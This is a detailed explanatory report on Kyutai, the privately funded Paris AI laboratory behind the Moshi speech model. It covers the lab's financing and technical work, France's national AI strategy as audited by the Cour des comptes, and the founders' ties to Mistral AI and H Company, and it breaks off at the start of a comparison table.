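# Kyutai and France's national AI strategy

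## What is Kyutai, and who pays for it?

Kyutai is a nonprofit AI laboratory in Paris. Three businessmen set it up in November 2023: Xavier Niel, founder of the telecoms group iliad; Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping group CMA CGM; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The laboratory has 20 to 30 people, works mostly on speech, and publishes what it makes. Its best-known work is Moshi, a model that can hold a spoken conversation in real time.

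Private donors pay for Kyutai, while the French state has run its own programme, the national AI strategy, since 2018. Discussions of either soon turn to AI sovereignty, the ability of a country, or of Europe, to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. Kyutai's chief executive, Patrick Pérez, was asked about this at a city hall hearing in September 2024, transcribed in Ville de Paris' *Audition #20 La recherche sur l'IA a Paris* (2024). Emile Meunier, a Green councillor, said France already felt like a digital colony and asked how eight researchers could keep up with the armies that American companies employ. Pérez replied that OpenAI had also started as a small nonprofit laboratory and had shaken Google within a few years.

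### The founders and their promise

Kyutai launched on 17 November 2023 at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris, and introduced six researchers (Kyutai, 2023). Four had worked at Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now named Meta. Alexandre Défossez had built models there that compress and generate sound. Edouard Grave had co-led the development of LLaMA, Meta's language model, and Hervé Jégou had directed the laboratory's Paris branch. Neil Zeghidour had since moved to Google DeepMind, where he started a team on generative audio. Laurent Mazaré had worked at trading firms and DeepMind, and Pérez came from the car-parts maker Valeo. A scientific committee of three advises them: Yejin Choi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

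Pérez told the Ville de Paris hearing that all six had studied at French schools and worked for American technology companies, mostly without leaving France. He said they left because the companies' laboratories published less and shared less code as competition increased, which some researchers would not accept.

Kyutai promises open science, which means publishing research methods, code and models so that anyone can check and reuse them. In their launch post, Kyutai's founders committed to sharing the models, code and technical details of every project, but they did not list training data. The narrower term "open weights" refers to a model's learned numbers, released so that others can run and adapt the model, with or without the training data. After visiting Kyutai's offices in the Marais, Filloux (2024) reported in *Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine* that it also files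 no patents.

Kyutai's nonprofit status makes hiring harder because the lab cannot offer shares or stock options. Filloux cites an estimate that a senior scientist at Facebook earns well over a million dollars a year. The team has stayed small, though counts differ. Défossez counted 22 people, including interns, in a June 2026 interview with Journal du Net, *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026). Less than three months later, Paquette (2026) wrote of about thirty researchers in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif*. The article appeared in L'Informé, a French news site in which Niel is a shareholder. Summer hiring could explain some of the gap, but Défossez works at Kyutai and gave the more exact number.

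### Where the money comes from

Kyutai is legally a *fonds de dotation*, a French endowment fund. The French economy ministry compares this form with a full foundation in *Fonds de dotation*, on economie.gouv.fr. Founders create an endowment fund by filing a declaration with the prefecture, and they may keep control of it. A foundation needs a government decree and must be independent of its founders. An endowment fund may also spend its capital if its statutes allow it, while a foundation must preserve its capital. Public subsidies to endowment funds are exceptional and require a minister's authorisation, according to the Centre français des fondations (2022) in *Le fonds de dotation nouveau souffle du mecenat*.

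This legal form suits rich patrons who want to spend a large sum over a few years while staying in charge. Pérez said in 2024 that Kyutai was preparing to become a public-interest foundation. Going by the ministry's description, this would require the three founders to give up control.

Kyutai announced at its launch that iliad and CMA CGM had each contributed €100 million. Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, joined as co-founder, but Kyutai gave no figure for its contribution. Kyutai put the total at "nearly €300 million already invested", which leaves a little under €100 million for Schmidt and any smaller donors. Filloux rounds this up to €300 million in three equal shares. Pérez told the Ville de Paris hearing that the true total was lower than the official figure of close to €300 million, but did not say by how much.

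Paquette describes the €300 million differently again, as money the founders promised in 2023 to invest by 2027. Taken literally, this conflicts with the description of the money as already invested in 2023. The donors may have committed the whole amount at the start and paid it in stages, but this is a guess, and the amount they have paid is unconfirmed. Endowment funds must publish their annual accounts in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, according to Associathèque's *Guide pratique fonds dotation 2025* (2025), so Kyutai's accounts should show how much it has received.

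Pérez said the two French gifts were one-off and the donors had no plan to add to them. He said the money would last some years, or fewer if the laboratory bought much more computing power, and that he had begun to look for other donors. Kyutai gets its computing power from Scaleway, iliad's cloud subsidiary. Niel said when Kyutai launched that Scaleway would supply Nvidia's H100 chips at cost, according to The Decoder's *French AI lab Kyutai secures $330 million*. Some of iliad's gift therefore returns to the iliad group, though without a profit margin.

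Pérez gave the councillors his own view of why the donors fund Kyutai. He said Schmidt wants AI to exist in Europe as well as America for geopolitical reasons, and that Niel and Saadé have other investments in French technology that benefit from a stronger field. The donors also get to talk to the researchers. Pérez denied that this is privileged access, since Kyutai shares its results with everybody, but talking to the people who built a model gives donors something that a published paper does not.

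### Moshi

Kyutai worked out of public view for eight months, then demonstrated Moshi, a voice assistant, on 3 July 2024. Kyutai said Moshi could speak with 70 different emotions. Bergen (2024) reported in *French billionaire Xavier Niel is building a ChatGPT competitor* that it resembled a voice product OpenAI had promised and then delayed over safety concerns. According to Pérez, eight people built Moshi in six months, while OpenAI had eighty people working on its own version for two years.

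Earlier voice assistants used a series of programs. One detected that the user had stopped talking, a second transcribed the words, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read it aloud. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems with this design. The delays at each stage add up to several seconds. Transcription discards tone of voice and background sound. The system also has to treat a conversation as a series of separate turns, although people talk over each other for 10 to 20% of the time they spend speaking.

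Moshi is a full-duplex speech model, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time, so either party can interrupt. It processes the user's audio and its own as two parallel streams, and it outputs audio continuously, even when that audio is silence. The design has no marker for the end of a turn. When the user interrupts, the incoming stream changes, and the model may respond by outputting silence. Kyutai trained it to do this on Fisher, a collection of recorded telephone conversations.

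A language model predicts the next item in a sequence, choosing from a fixed list, and raw sound does not come in that form. Kyutai converts it with Mimi, a codec, which is a program that compresses sound into codes and turns the codes back into sound. Mimi divides speech into 12.5 frames a second, each 80 milliseconds long, and describes each frame with eight codes, each picked from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, a code takes 11 bits and a frame takes 88. At 12.5 frames a second, that is 1,100 bits a second, or the 1.1 kilobits per second that Défossez and colleagues report.

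The team trained the first of the eight codes to imitate the output of WavLM, an existing speech model, so that it carries mainly linguistic content. The other seven carry the fine detail of the sound, such as the timbre of the voice. In an earlier version, all eight formed one chain, and each code corrected the error left by the previous ones. Sound quality suffered because the first code had to carry both kinds of information, so the team moved it out of the chain and ran it alongside.

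Even at this low frame rate, eight codes per frame come to 100 codes per second of speech, compared with three or four units of text per second of spoken English. Five minutes of audio would need 30,000 steps, too many for a large model to run one by one while somebody waits. Moshi therefore splits the work between two networks. A large one runs once per frame, and a much smaller one then fills in the codes within that frame. The large network began as Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai trained from scratch on English text.

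Moshi also predicts the text of what it is about to say before it predicts the sound. The paper calls this an "inner monologue", and it markedly improves the quality of Moshi's sentences. According to *RetroThinker*, a 2026 paper by other researchers who build on the model, at every step the large network takes in the user's audio, Moshi's text and Moshi's audio, and predicts the next piece of text. The small network then predicts eight audio codes.

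Moshi's delay follows from its frame length. It needs 80 milliseconds to receive a frame, and it produces the codes for fine detail one frame later than the code for content, which adds another 80. The theoretical delay is therefore 160 milliseconds, but the team measured 200 in practice, compared with an average of 230 in human conversation across ten languages. The team used an L4, a fairly modest Nvidia data-centre chip, for the measurement, according to a slide deck by Défossez, Kyutai's *Moshi*. A reduced version of Moshi runs on a MacBook Pro.

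Moshi answers about as fast as a person does, but not as well. According to the same slides, it replies too quickly, stays silent or misses the point, and at the first demonstration it tended to interrupt Zeghidour. Two years later, Défossez still described it to Journal du Net as a research prototype that could not use other software or reason through a problem.

Moshi was a first, but in a narrower sense than Kyutai's phrase "world first" suggests. An older system, dGSLM, was already full-duplex but could not run live. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) credits Moshi as the first open-source dialogue system that takes speech as input, produces speech as output and works in real time.

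In September 2024 Kyutai published a 70-page paper, along with the model's weights and the code to run it. The weights are under a CC-BY licence, according to the model card, Kyutai's *moshika pytorch bf16*, so anyone can use them, even in a commercial product, if they give credit.

Although Kyutai is a French laboratory, the model spoke only English. Pérez explained that the web has far more English audio and that the standard tests are in English. He had been asking French broadcasters and publishers for recordings, but they were wary, objecting that China and the United States would profit from anything Kyutai released openly. He told the councillors that this is what open source means.

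### From speech to vision and world models

Hibiki, released in February 2025, was Kyutai's first speech model to handle French. It translates spoken French into spoken English while the speaker is still talking, in a copy of the speaker's voice (Kyutai, 2025). In May, Kyutai released Unmute, which adds speech to an ordinary text model. Unmute returns to something like the older design, with separate programs for language and speech, but cuts the delay by starting to speak before the text model has finished its reply (Kyutai, 2025). This is a sensible choice because Moshi can't be more intelligent than the text model inside it, whereas Unmute can use a stronger one. Kyutai has also made Invincible Voice, which helps people with motor neurone disease communicate, and has worked with CMA CGM to supply the synthetic voice that reads out articles from the newspaper *La Provence*. Other AI companies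 also reuse its speech models.

The laboratory has since broadened its research. MoshiVis lets Moshi discuss a still image, and Défossez told Journal du Net in June 2026 that the team was starting on video. Its newest line of research is world models, which predict how a scene will change over time. Kyutai plans several for different uses, and Défossez named robotics and self-driving among the applications its young researchers are working towards. He thinks the laboratory's most lasting effect will come from training those researchers rather than from any single model.

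### Gradium and Kyutai Transfer

Pérez told the councillors in 2024 that Kyutai could give everything away and businesses could still grow up around it, bringing some value back to the founders and some income to the laboratory. He was in no hurry, and he did not want fundraising to distract the researchers.

The first such business was Gradium, a start-up that some of Kyutai's researchers launched in 2025 and that raised €60 million with support from the same three backers, Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, according to Paquette. Gradium is a separate company, and its existence alone does not fund Kyutai's research.

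Kyutai Transfer is a commercial company meant to earn money from Kyutai's technologies and discoveries. The laboratory opened it in the summer of 2026 without announcing it, and Paquette revealed it on 2 September. Its statutes allow it to sell consulting, expertise, training and assistance. It can also create new ventures or take stakes in them, provided it respects the commitment to open science and to the "democratisation" of AI. The timing makes sense if the founders' money covers the period to 2027 and no second gift is coming.

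Paquette asks whether Kyutai is now on OpenAI's path. OpenAI began in 2015 inside a nonprofit and, by his account, developed a commercial company alongside it in 2025 to raise capital. Paquette asked a Kyutai spokeswoman about the change in its business model. Transfer, she says, will work like the subsidiaries of many other nonprofits, such as the Institut Curie, a French cancer research and treatment centre, or the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. She adds that partnerships will use Kyutai's know-how and help sustain its research, and that Kyutai will go on publishing all its work, including work for paying partners. Paquette objects that billionaires neither created nor support those two institutions.

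The retort is fair, but it concerns who backs Kyutai, and the comparison with OpenAI depends more on what Transfer sells. A company that sells advice and training can publish its models and still find customers, while one that has to repay large investors with revenue from its models has a strong reason to keep them closed. Transfer looks mostly like the first sort, judging by the statutes as Paquette reports them. The main concern is its power to take stakes in start-ups, since a start-up may well want technology that its competitors cannot download. The safeguards against this are a clause in the statutes and a spokeswoman's assurance, and the law allows Kyutai's founders to keep control of it as long as it remains an endowment fund.

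## What has the French state done for AI under Macron, and where does Kyutai fit?

President Emmanuel Macron announced the national AI strategy in March 2018, after the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on what France should do about AI. The strategy is now in its third phase. The fullest account of the first two is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit body. The auditors credit the state with strong research and a lively group of start-ups, but fault it for doing little for anyone who isn't an AI specialist. Kyutai developed alongside this programme with private funding.

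### Phase one, 2018 to 2022

The state planned to spend €1.53 billion in the first phase and committed about €1.27 billion. Research got the largest share, 46%, and defence and security got more than a quarter. Research received €588 million, more than the €445 million planned, but the state committed only €114 million of the €390 million meant for the economy and none of the €128 million meant for university courses below doctoral level. All these figures are approximate, because the officials in charge had not kept proper track and struggled to reconstruct them for the auditors.

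The research money paid for four university institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, with 150 research chairs between them. It also paid for Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris that opened in 2019. Research teams can use it cheaply, or for free if they publish their work.

The Jean Zay supercomputer supported an early French attempt at an open language model. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the BigScience project, which the company Hugging Face coordinated, according to the government dossier *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025). They produced Bloom, which the Court of Accounts rates as about equal to OpenAI's GPT-3. Nobody turned Bloom into a product like ChatGPT. The court blames weak governance, which left the project without enough money or a group of companies behind it. Kyutai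 started in 2023 with the same commitment to openness, but with a small team in charge and far more money.

### Phase two, 2023 to 2025

In November 2021 the government announced a second phase of its AI strategy, meant to spread AI through the economy. The money would come from France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan. The government promised €1.5 billion but budgeted €1.055 billion, about 30% less.

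Generative AI was not among the three original goals, and it did not emerge as a priority when officials consulted widely among scientists to design a research programme for this phase. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, France looked almost completely dependent on foreign technology in this field. The state added generative AI as a fourth priority in 2023 and cut other schemes.

The table shows how the Court of Accounts breaks down the phase-two budget, in millions of euros, with commitments and payments up to 30 June 2025.

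| Strand | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 687.9 | 525.4 | 136.3 |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136.2 | 109.2 | 50.2 |
| Adoption by companies | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

The auditors' headline figure, that the state had used 35% of the credits by that date, measures payments as a share of the money already committed. Payments came to 27% of the programmed budget.

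The largest scheme, the nine university centres for research and teaching called AI Clusters, shows why so little money had been paid out. The government announced them in November 2021 and committed the first money in November 2024. By then it had cut the budget from €450 million to €360 million and the term from seven years to five. Any investment above €15 million needs the prime minister's approval, which takes months, and officials also waited for annual events such as the VivaTech trade fair to get political confirmation. Some of the delay came from checking the projects carefully, as a state must when it spends public money. Still, in those three years Kyutai's founders set up their laboratory, hired a team and released Moshi.

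In its February 2025 dossier, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle wrote that the state had invested more than €2.5 billion in AI since 2018. That figure is the sum of the two phases' planned budgets. The auditors found commitments of about €2.1 billion, and because payments have been slow, the state has actually paid out considerably less.

### What the auditors praised and what they criticised

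France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number of any country. A Stanford University index ranked it third in the world in 2023 for research, training and infrastructure. It also rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index. The auditors date the fifth place to September 2025, but the government had already reported it that February. Rankings depend heavily on what they count. The government's dossier puts France seventh in the world and second in the European Union by papers at AI conferences.

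At the beginning of 2023 France had one company working on generative models, and within months it had about ten. By 2025 it had more than 1,000 AI start-ups of all kinds, twice as many as in 2021, and they had raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. The auditors think the state helped. The national AI coordinator met many founders before they created their companies, and a call for projects named "digital commons for generative AI" encouraged some of them to build open models.

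Public grants can't explain much of this, though. The call had a budget of €58 million and had paid out €9 million by mid-2025, a small fraction of what private investors put in. The researchers France had trained over the previous decades probably mattered more.

Critics mostly fault the strategy for reaching few people. Phase two was supposed to spread AI through the economy, yet 1% of the budget went to helping companies adopt it. The only scheme for this, IA Booster, had its budget cut from €25 million to €10 million. About 700 small and medium-sized companies paid for a first diagnosis of what AI could do for them, and about 120 went on to plan a project. The national coordinator's own office considers the results mixed.

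The state cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital technology and education after more than two years of preparation, although the prime minister had already announced its launch. Public services received nothing from phase two. Ministries were due in June 2025 to present plans for using AI, but the plans had too little content to present. According to the auditors, about a third of Villani's 2018 recommendations have yet to receive serious work.

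Kyutai does little about any of these failings. It is a research laboratory, so its founders' money strengthens research, which was already the strongest part of French AI. Its open models could help with adoption if companies and ministries used them, but someone would also have to pay to put them to use.

### Phase three and the missing coordinator

The government announced the third phase on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. It has four priorities: computing, talent, faster use of AI, and trustworthy AI. In July a plan called "Osez l'IA" (Dare to use AI) set the goal that every large French group, 80% of small and medium-sized companies and half of the very smallest should use AI by 2030. These targets respond to the auditors' main complaint, at least on paper.

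The funding was less impressive, and much of it was not new. The government set aside €100 million for ambitious applied projects, but €170 million for cloud services and computing came from an existing strategy, and €40 million for research chairs was left over from phase two. The Court of Accounts judged the announced funding far below the €280 million a year that the state had committed in phase two. The government had also launched phase three without thoroughly evaluating the first two.

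The state has since announced another €655 million, in June 2026. The figure comes from *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question put to the AI minister the following month by Valentin, a deputy from the right-wing Union des droites pour la République. He complains that the post of national AI coordinator stood empty from July 2025 to March 2026, and that nobody steered the strategy during those eight months. He attributes this finding to the Court of Accounts, but its report came out four months before the vacancy ended, so it is safer to treat this as his own claim.

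If he is right, the gap mattered, because the coordinator's office consisted of little more than the coordinator and a deputy. The auditors had asked the government to replace the office by the end of 2025 with a properly staffed general secretariat for AI under the prime minister. By Valentin's dates, the coordinator's post was vacant when that deadline passed.

### How Kyutai's money compares with the state's

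The part of the state's budget most comparable to Kyutai is phase two's strand for generative AI and computing. The state budgeted €136.2 million for this strand, less than half of the nearly €300 million that Kyutai's founders pledged. By mid-2025 the state had paid out €50.2 million, of which €39.6 million went to enlarging Jean Zay and €10.6 million to everything else in the strand. These payments cannot be fairly compared with the pledge, because it is unclear how much of the pledge the donors have paid.

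The comparison understates the state's contribution. It leaves out the €688 million for research and higher education, the salaries of public researchers, and running costs such as the €3.4 million a year that the national research centre CNRS pays for Jean Zay's electricity. Officials estimate that France 2030 as a whole had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024. The periods also differ, since phase two ended in 2025 and Kyutai's money is supposed to last until 2027. Kyutai also benefits from public spending outside AI budgets, such as its founding researchers' education at French schools. Any tax relief the donors claimed on their gifts would also be a public contribution.

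Kyutai's money is also far more concentrated. The main AI research programme in France 2030 has €73 million for nine projects and more than fifty teams, with 150 researchers and 150 new doctoral students. Kyutai's founders pledged about four times as much for a laboratory of twenty to thirty people. The real gap is narrower, because universities and institutes already pay many of the researchers in the public programme. But training a large model takes a lot of computing power in one place, and Kyutai's founders gave it the money to buy that.

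### Has Kyutai received public money?

The Court of Accounts never mentions Kyutai by name and records no grant to it, no public computing time and no formal role in the strategy. This is weak evidence that Kyutai received no state support, because the auditors don't name Mistral AI either, and Mistral has received support from France 2030. Their list of companies that help pay for the nine AI Clusters includes Meta and Huawei, but not Kyutai or its two French backers, iliad and CMA CGM.

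In its dossier, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle presents Kyutai as a private laboratory and uses it to show that large French companies have embraced AI. It gives two different examples of what France 2030 supports: a project in which Mistral and its partners use the collections of the national library and the audiovisual archive to improve language models in French, and an image generator from the start-up Photoroom.

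Kyutai had less reason than most laboratories to apply for public help, although it looks like a reasonable candidate. Jean Zay supports open research, and the digital commons call was for open generative models. But researchers request more than five times the computing time that Jean Zay can offer, and Kyutai can rent chips from Scaleway at cost. Its status as an endowment fund also left the state less freedom to fund it.

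### The Paris summit

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which representatives of more than 100 countries attended. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance. About sixty countries, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, adopted a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

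The summit also produced Current AI, an international foundation for AI in the public interest, meant to promote data, openness and accountability. Its aims overlap with Kyutai's promise of open science. Nine months later, the auditors were still urging the government to put Current AI and the summit's other commitments into practice.

AI safety researchers and some company heads complained that the summit had pushed severe risks aside. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity. The French government took a broader view of risk. In his preface to the government's dossier, published days before the summit, Prime Minister François Bayrou called people's fears of AI legitimate. His answer was education, public debate, a role for workers and unions in regulating AI, and a new institute to evaluate AI systems.

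The critics have a good case, judging by the summit texts that the auditors list. These cover public-interest AI, the environment, working life, international governance and human control over weapons that use AI. These are serious subjects, but none of the texts is mainly about the danger that the most capable general models might escape human control or help somebody cause mass casualties. The auditors call the summit a success chiefly because it raised France's standing abroad, which is a different standard from the critics'.

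Kyutai released Hibiki, its speech translator, in the same month, but it has no part in the auditors' account of the summit.

### The €109 billion

Macron's government also used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in France over the coming years, mostly for data centres and computing. This is about a hundred times the budget of phase two, but very little of it is for research. The United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield made the largest pledges, and iliad also announced investments. One of the biggest projects is a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus backed by the state investment bank Bpifrance, an Emirati investment fund and two large AI companies.

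Building on this scale takes years. The government had chosen 35 sites for data centres and expected high-capacity grid connections to be available there from 2027, so those sites are unlikely to be running at full power by late 2026. Other projects were further along, and the grid operator was already connecting 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in early 2025. In July 2026 Valentin still listed the €109 billion among the government's announcements and contrasted it with the strategy's results.

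The auditors accept that private investors will have to pay for most of the computing France needs, because the state can't afford it. They want the government to negotiate access for other users, including public researchers. Without such terms, France could host many chips that its laboratories can't use.

### INESIA

The institute Bayrou had in mind is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government launched in January 2025. It has no legal structure of its own and is a network of four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and PEReN, a team of experts on digital regulation. Kyutai is not a member. The prime minister's security and defence secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise run INESIA jointly.

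INESIA analyses systemic risks to national security, supports the bodies that regulate AI, and evaluates how well and how safely AI models work. France joined the international network of AI safety institutes through INESIA, alongside countries such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. INESIA was the first institute of its kind in the European Union. The government called it the first in Europe, but the United Kingdom already had one.

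The state budgeted €36 million for INESIA under phase two. By 30 June 2025 it had committed none of it and had not chosen an agency to manage it. INESIA's members have their own budgets and staff, so they could begin work without this money. In November 2025 the Court of Accounts asked the government to speed up INESIA's development, partly because companies would be more willing to adopt AI if they could trust it.

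## How is Kyutai connected to Xavier Niel's other interests, Mistral AI and H Company?

Kyutai's closest ties are to Xavier Niel, who funds it through iliad and supplies its computing power. He has also invested in several of the start-ups connected to it, including Mistral AI, which sells language models, and H Company, which builds software agents for businesses. Kyutai has no formal role in the state's AI programme.

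### What Niel owns

Niel made his first money as a teenager, partly from adult chat rooms on Minitel, a French online service that predated the web. He founded iliad in 1999 and undercut the established telecoms companies with a brand called Free. He has owned 96% of the group since 2021, according to *This hacker-turned telecom mogul could be Europe’s tech savior* (Walt, 2025), so its €100 million gift to Kyutai was very nearly a gift from him. Iliad's core profit for the first half of 2026 was €2 billion, according to *French telco Iliad's core profit rises 2% on Italy strength* (Marchandon and Latrache, 2026). At that rate, it earns €100 million in about nine days.

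Niel also funds much of what French start-ups need early on. Kima Ventures, the investment firm he launched in 2010, invests about €15 million a year in more than 120 founders, or roughly €125,000 each. In 2013 he opened 42, a network of tuition-free coding schools. In 2017 he opened Station F, a start-up campus in a disused Paris rail yard that he had spent €250 million converting. About 11,000 start-ups apply each year, and it has room for 1,000.

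All this gives him political access. Philippe Moreau Chevrolet, a communications consultant, told Walt that anyone in tech who comes to France needs to meet Macron and Niel, and that Niel is sometimes the more powerful of the two. During the Paris summit, Niel brought Macron and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to an event at Station F.

### Scaleway and the data centres

Scaleway, iliad's cloud company, supplies Kyutai with Nvidia chips at cost, which makes the donors' money last longer. The arrangement also ties the laboratory to a single supplier owned by one of its donors, and Kyutai would presumably pay more elsewhere. Scaleway gains a steady user for machines it has to pay for anyway.

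iliad announced the laboratory and the machines together. In September 2023 it promised €200 million for AI, to cover an Nvidia supercomputer for its cloud business, a research centre in Paris and an annual conference at Station F, according to News.mc. Kyutai's €100 million appears to be half of that sum. "To influence the AI market, you need computing power," Niel said at the time.

Just before the Paris summit in February 2025, iliad announced a much larger figure, €3 billion. Reuters' *Iliad to invest $3.1 billion to boost AI infrastructure in Europe* (2025) described it as money for data centres and computing. Lennighan's *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI* (2025) points out that it covered plans already under way. About €2.5 billion was for OpCore, iliad's data-centre business, and the rest included the €100 million that iliad had given Kyutai in 2023. Kyutai therefore accounts for about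 3% of what iliad calls its AI investment. Scaleway had added about 5,000 chips, according to Capacity's *Iliad Group commits €3bn in European AI infrastructure push*.

The projects have since grown. In November 2025 the electricity company EDF (2025) announced exclusive negotiations with OpCore to build a data centre on the site of an old power station at Montereau, outside Paris. OpCore, by then a joint venture between iliad and funds run by the investment firm InfraVia, would invest about €4 billion there, more than the whole February programme. In May 2026 iliad and Scaleway joined EDF, Orange and four other companies in a bid to host one of the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running models (EDF, 2026).

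Torregano (2026) argues in *Iliad* that iliad now focuses less on recruiting subscribers than on earning more from existing ones, to pay for its cloud and AI ambitions. According to W.Media's *The iliad Group expands data center business* (2026), iliad dates its strategy of building a European cloud, AI and data centre business to 2023. It founded Kyutai the same year.

### Why Niel funds a nonprofit

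At Kyutai's launch, Niel said he wanted "something different, a nonprofit in France, in Europe, to help the ecosystem". He expected people to use AI in their daily lives, and he wanted Europeans to be able to create models and keep them open. French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* quotes the speech and interprets it to mean that he wants France to control its digital destiny. In a 2025 interview with Walt, Niel said he wanted more people to start companies and more investors to come from abroad. "Let's stop asking our politicians to do everything," he told her. He also thinks Europe must stop relying on American cloud computing.

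On that last point his beliefs match his business interests, because Scaleway sells a European alternative. iliad earns money from internet access, cloud services and data centres, and a bigger French AI industry would buy more of all three. Thomas Reynaud, who runs iliad and chairs OpCore, argued similarly when he announced the partnership with InfraVia (2025) that Europe needed independent data centres more than ever to support its own AI industry. He may well be right, but he has a commercial interest in the argument because his companies sell data centre services.

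None of this makes Niel's stated reasons insincere. His gift looks more like philanthropy that suits his business than a disguised investment. If he had wanted only a financial return, he could have bought €100 million of shares in AI companies instead. Kyutai's open models are also available to iliad's competitors, and anyone can run them on an American cloud service or, in some cases, on a laptop. Still, iliad gets a well-known research laboratory to show to customers and politicians.

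### His stakes in AI start-ups

Press reports and investors' announcements name Niel as a backer of at least six AI companies, but don't give the size of his stakes. He joined Mistral's first funding round alongside Saadé and Schmidt, according to Bloomberg (2023). Tech.eu's *Ex-Deepmind employees raise $220M for "AGI" model* (2024) lists him and Schmidt, but not Saadé, as investors in H's first round. Walt reports that he also invested in Hugging Face and Poolside through Kima, and French Tech Journal names Saadé as another Poolside investor. All three of Kyutai's founding donors also backed Gradium, the voice start-up that came out of the laboratory. Any of these investors may have sold shares since the reports were published.

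The sixth company is AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun, a member of Kyutai's scientific committee, set up in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Cathay Capital, one of its main investors, published a longer list of backers in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution*. The list includes Niel, Schmidt and ZEBOX Ventures, a fund linked to Saadé's shipping group.

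AMI works on world models, which are also Kyutai's newest line of research. Niel and Schmidt have therefore funded work on the same subject both as donors to Kyutai and as investors in AMI. AMI has raised about three times as much as Kyutai's founders pledged, so Kyutai will find it hard to compete for the same researchers.

### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, who had both worked at Meta. They raised $113 million in June and released their first model, Mistral 7B, in September, two months before Kyutai launched. The company sells access to its models, an assistant called Le Chat and computing power. It releases the weights of some models, and in June 2026 Mensch announced another open-weight model for that summer, according to *On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

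Mistral has become far larger than Kyutai. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The French state has a stake through its investment bank, Bpifrance, which Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists among the existing shareholders that invested again. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion, ten times the total pledged to Kyutai, at a valuation above €21 billion. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine*, calls this the largest funding round by any European technology company.

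Niel's telecoms business also helps Mistral find users. In February 2025 Free began offering its mobile customers a free year of Le Chat's paid version, which normally costs €17.99 a month. iliad had 15.5 million subscribers in France, according to Reuters. It also sells computing to Mistral, and Niel, its owner, was one of Mistral's first investors. Kyutai has no product on that scale for Free to distribute.

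### H Company

H had a harder start. It announced a first round of $220 million in May 2024, before it had released a product. It said it would work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Four of its five founders came from DeepMind. Its backers included Amazon, Samsung, Bpifrance and Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury group LVMH and father of Niel's partner. According to SiliconANGLE's *H, a new Paris-based AI startup, raises $220M from prominent investors* (2024), it is incorporated as H.ai SAS, a common form of French private company.

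Three of H's founders, Karl Tuyls, Daan Wierstra and Julien Perolat, left within about three months. Sifted's *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H* (2024) reported that the company blamed "operational differences". Tuyls told The Information that there had also been business disagreements. In November the chief executive, Charles Kantor, told Fortune (2024) that H had less money than its competitors and would need more.

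In June 2025 Gautier Cloix, who had run the French business of the American data company Palantir, replaced Kantor. H Company's *Governance Update* (2025) described the founders as "fully committed", but only Laurent Sifre, the chief technology officer, kept a job there. Kantor remained a shareholder. Cloix said the founders who left had wanted to do more theoretical research (Jones, 2025, *After founders flee hot French AI startup*). He planned to concentrate on two or three large customers that year and send engineers to work in their offices. LVMH, Amazon and Samsung, all connected to H's investors, had shown interest.

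H's agents look at a screen, then click and type much as a person would. In March 2026, its Holo3 model completed 78.85% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, a record at the time. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) explains how the company trained the model. H started with Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Coding agents then built imitation business websites from scratch and wrote tasks for them, and scripts checked whether the model had completed each one. H also tests its models on longer office jobs. In one, the agent reads equipment prices from a PDF, compares them with each employee's remaining budget, and emails everyone an approval or a refusal.

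H released the weights of the smaller Holo3 model and sold access to the larger one. By late 2026 it had added two Holo4 models, which can also write code and call other programs, and it has released the weights of both (H Company). It earns money by running the models for customers. Cloix was still in charge in December 2026, when *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran* (Boero, 2026) described an agent that works in a company's software but stops before placing an order. H has moved a long way from pursuing AGI, but its business is clearer than it was in 2024.

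### The three organisations compared

| | Kyutai | Mistral AI | H Company |
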